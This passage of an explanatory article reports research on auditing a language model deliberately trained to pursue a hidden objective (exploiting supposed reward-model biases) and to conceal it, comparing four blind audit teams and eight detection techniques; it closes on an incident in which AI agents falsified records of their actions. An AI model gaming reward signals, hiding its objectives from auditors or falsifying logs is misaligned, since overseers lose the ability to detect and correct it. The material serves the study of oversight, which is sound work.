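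After this training, the model also exploited the other five mistakes much more often, although it had never received a reward for doing so. It also exploited mistakes that it had only just read about. In one test, it received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models score answers with code blocks higher. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, it put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. Claims about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

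Rewarding the 47 tricks had therefore taught the model a broader objective, to do whatever it believed reward models liked. An auditor who listed every rewarded trick would have missed the other five, along with any the model might learn about later. The model showed much less of this behaviour when the researchers left out the invented documents, so what it learned from the rewards depended on what it already believed about reward models.

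The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective. One of the mistakes they invented was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit being influenced by such mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the model also practised resisting attempts to make it reveal the objective.

### Four teams investigate

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and find related behaviours. This habit was one of the five that training had never rewarded. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed mistakes of reward models and identify more than 90 per cent of those mistakes.

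| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Working hours, all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Features from a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Questioning the model, then features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Questioning the model, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

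The hours measure the time until a team discovered that the model knew about the supposed mistakes. All three successful teams discovered this by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01 per cent of the 4.5 million pretraining sequences they received. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active and found one linked to the documents.

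Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note about what not to mention, and the model continued from there. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to a fictional Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents another way. The language model that wrote them had reused a few fictional names, and a search for one of those names brought up a document.

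Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the model's odd behaviours. The model would list all 52 mistakes to anyone who asked about the Oxford study, but Team 4 had no particular reason to ask. The team also couldn't rule out that training had directly taught the model each odd behaviour because, unlike the other teams, it couldn't look for examples in the data.

This result should concern anyone who audits a model from outside the company that made it. It is also less encouraging for self-generated signals than three successes out of four might suggest, because the successful teams found text that described the objective, and a goal learned from millions of game results or votes may not be written down anywhere. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives may never appear explicitly in the training data, which could make them harder to find. However, they also trained their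 model not to reveal its objective, which may have made their test unrealistically hard.

### Eight techniques for finding an objective

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques. Because they already knew the answer this time, they could show only that a search would have worked, not that an auditor would have thought to try it.

| Technique | What it revealed | Main weakness |
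|---|---|---|
| Searching the data for keywords | A few searches, such as "Python" with "CamelCase", found the documents | The auditor has to know what to look for |
| Searching the data by meaning | Team 1's sentence brought up an invented document in 20th place | Usually fails when the query is an example of the behaviour |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 16% of answers described specific learned habits | May fail with models that keep secrets better |
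| Having the model write in other voices | 11.4% of narrated passages revealed the mistakes | So did 2.4% of passages written with no prompt at all |
| Inspecting active features | Found the objective even from examples of the behaviour | Team 1 looked through almost 200 features |
| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Found relevant features when the researchers changed their activity strongly | Requires an example of the behaviour, and the effects often ran in the opposite direction to the one expected |
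| Inspecting features active whenever the assistant's turn begins | Two of 83 such features concerned the mistakes | The researchers had the idea only after seeing one of these features |
| Adding random noise to internal activity | Less than 1% of answers revealed the secret | Too weak to use alone |

Team 1 quickly found the documents using sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later found the same ones with an ordinary search by meaning, which used a small open-source model and needed no access to the model under audit. Team 1's features may therefore have responded only to the subject of the team's sentence, without revealing anything the model was hiding.

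The features helped where the search failed. When the assistant had put chocolate in a recipe, a search by meaning would mostly return other text about recipes. With the features, an auditor could connect the chocolate to what the model had learned about reward models. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can help in principle, but that only further blind tests would show whether they help in realistic audits. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to rank the methods.

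### Changing the training or opening it to investigators

Developers could try to make wrong goals less rewarding. The CoinRun experiment supports this approach, but only for a confusion that someone has already noticed, because the researchers knew which object to move. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to outsiders, which would address the gap their tests exposed. That reward would also need auditing, because agents could earn it by raising false alarms.

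Whether to train models to write readable reasoning is more disputed. A common objection is that training on the reasoning teaches models to conceal things in it. One LessWrong reader agrees that this is likely if training penalises signs of cheating in the reasoning while still rewarding completed tasks, since the best strategy is then to cheat without writing about it. The reader argues that a separate training phase that rewards only clarity would not create this conflict.

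The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason for caution. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but apparently did not try to falsify their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on the reasoning may explain it. If so, those efforts helped preserve the investigators' best evidence about the agents' motives.

Some LessWrong readers argue that AI companies should give neutral investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and that the law should require this if companies don't offer it. METR praises OpenAI's cooperation as a strong precedent and worries about discouraging other companies from volunteering. A legal duty would make investigators less dependent on companies' goodwill. They would still need a working copy of the model to test an explanation of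 its behaviour, and after the July attack OpenAI said that even its own researchers no longer had access to one.
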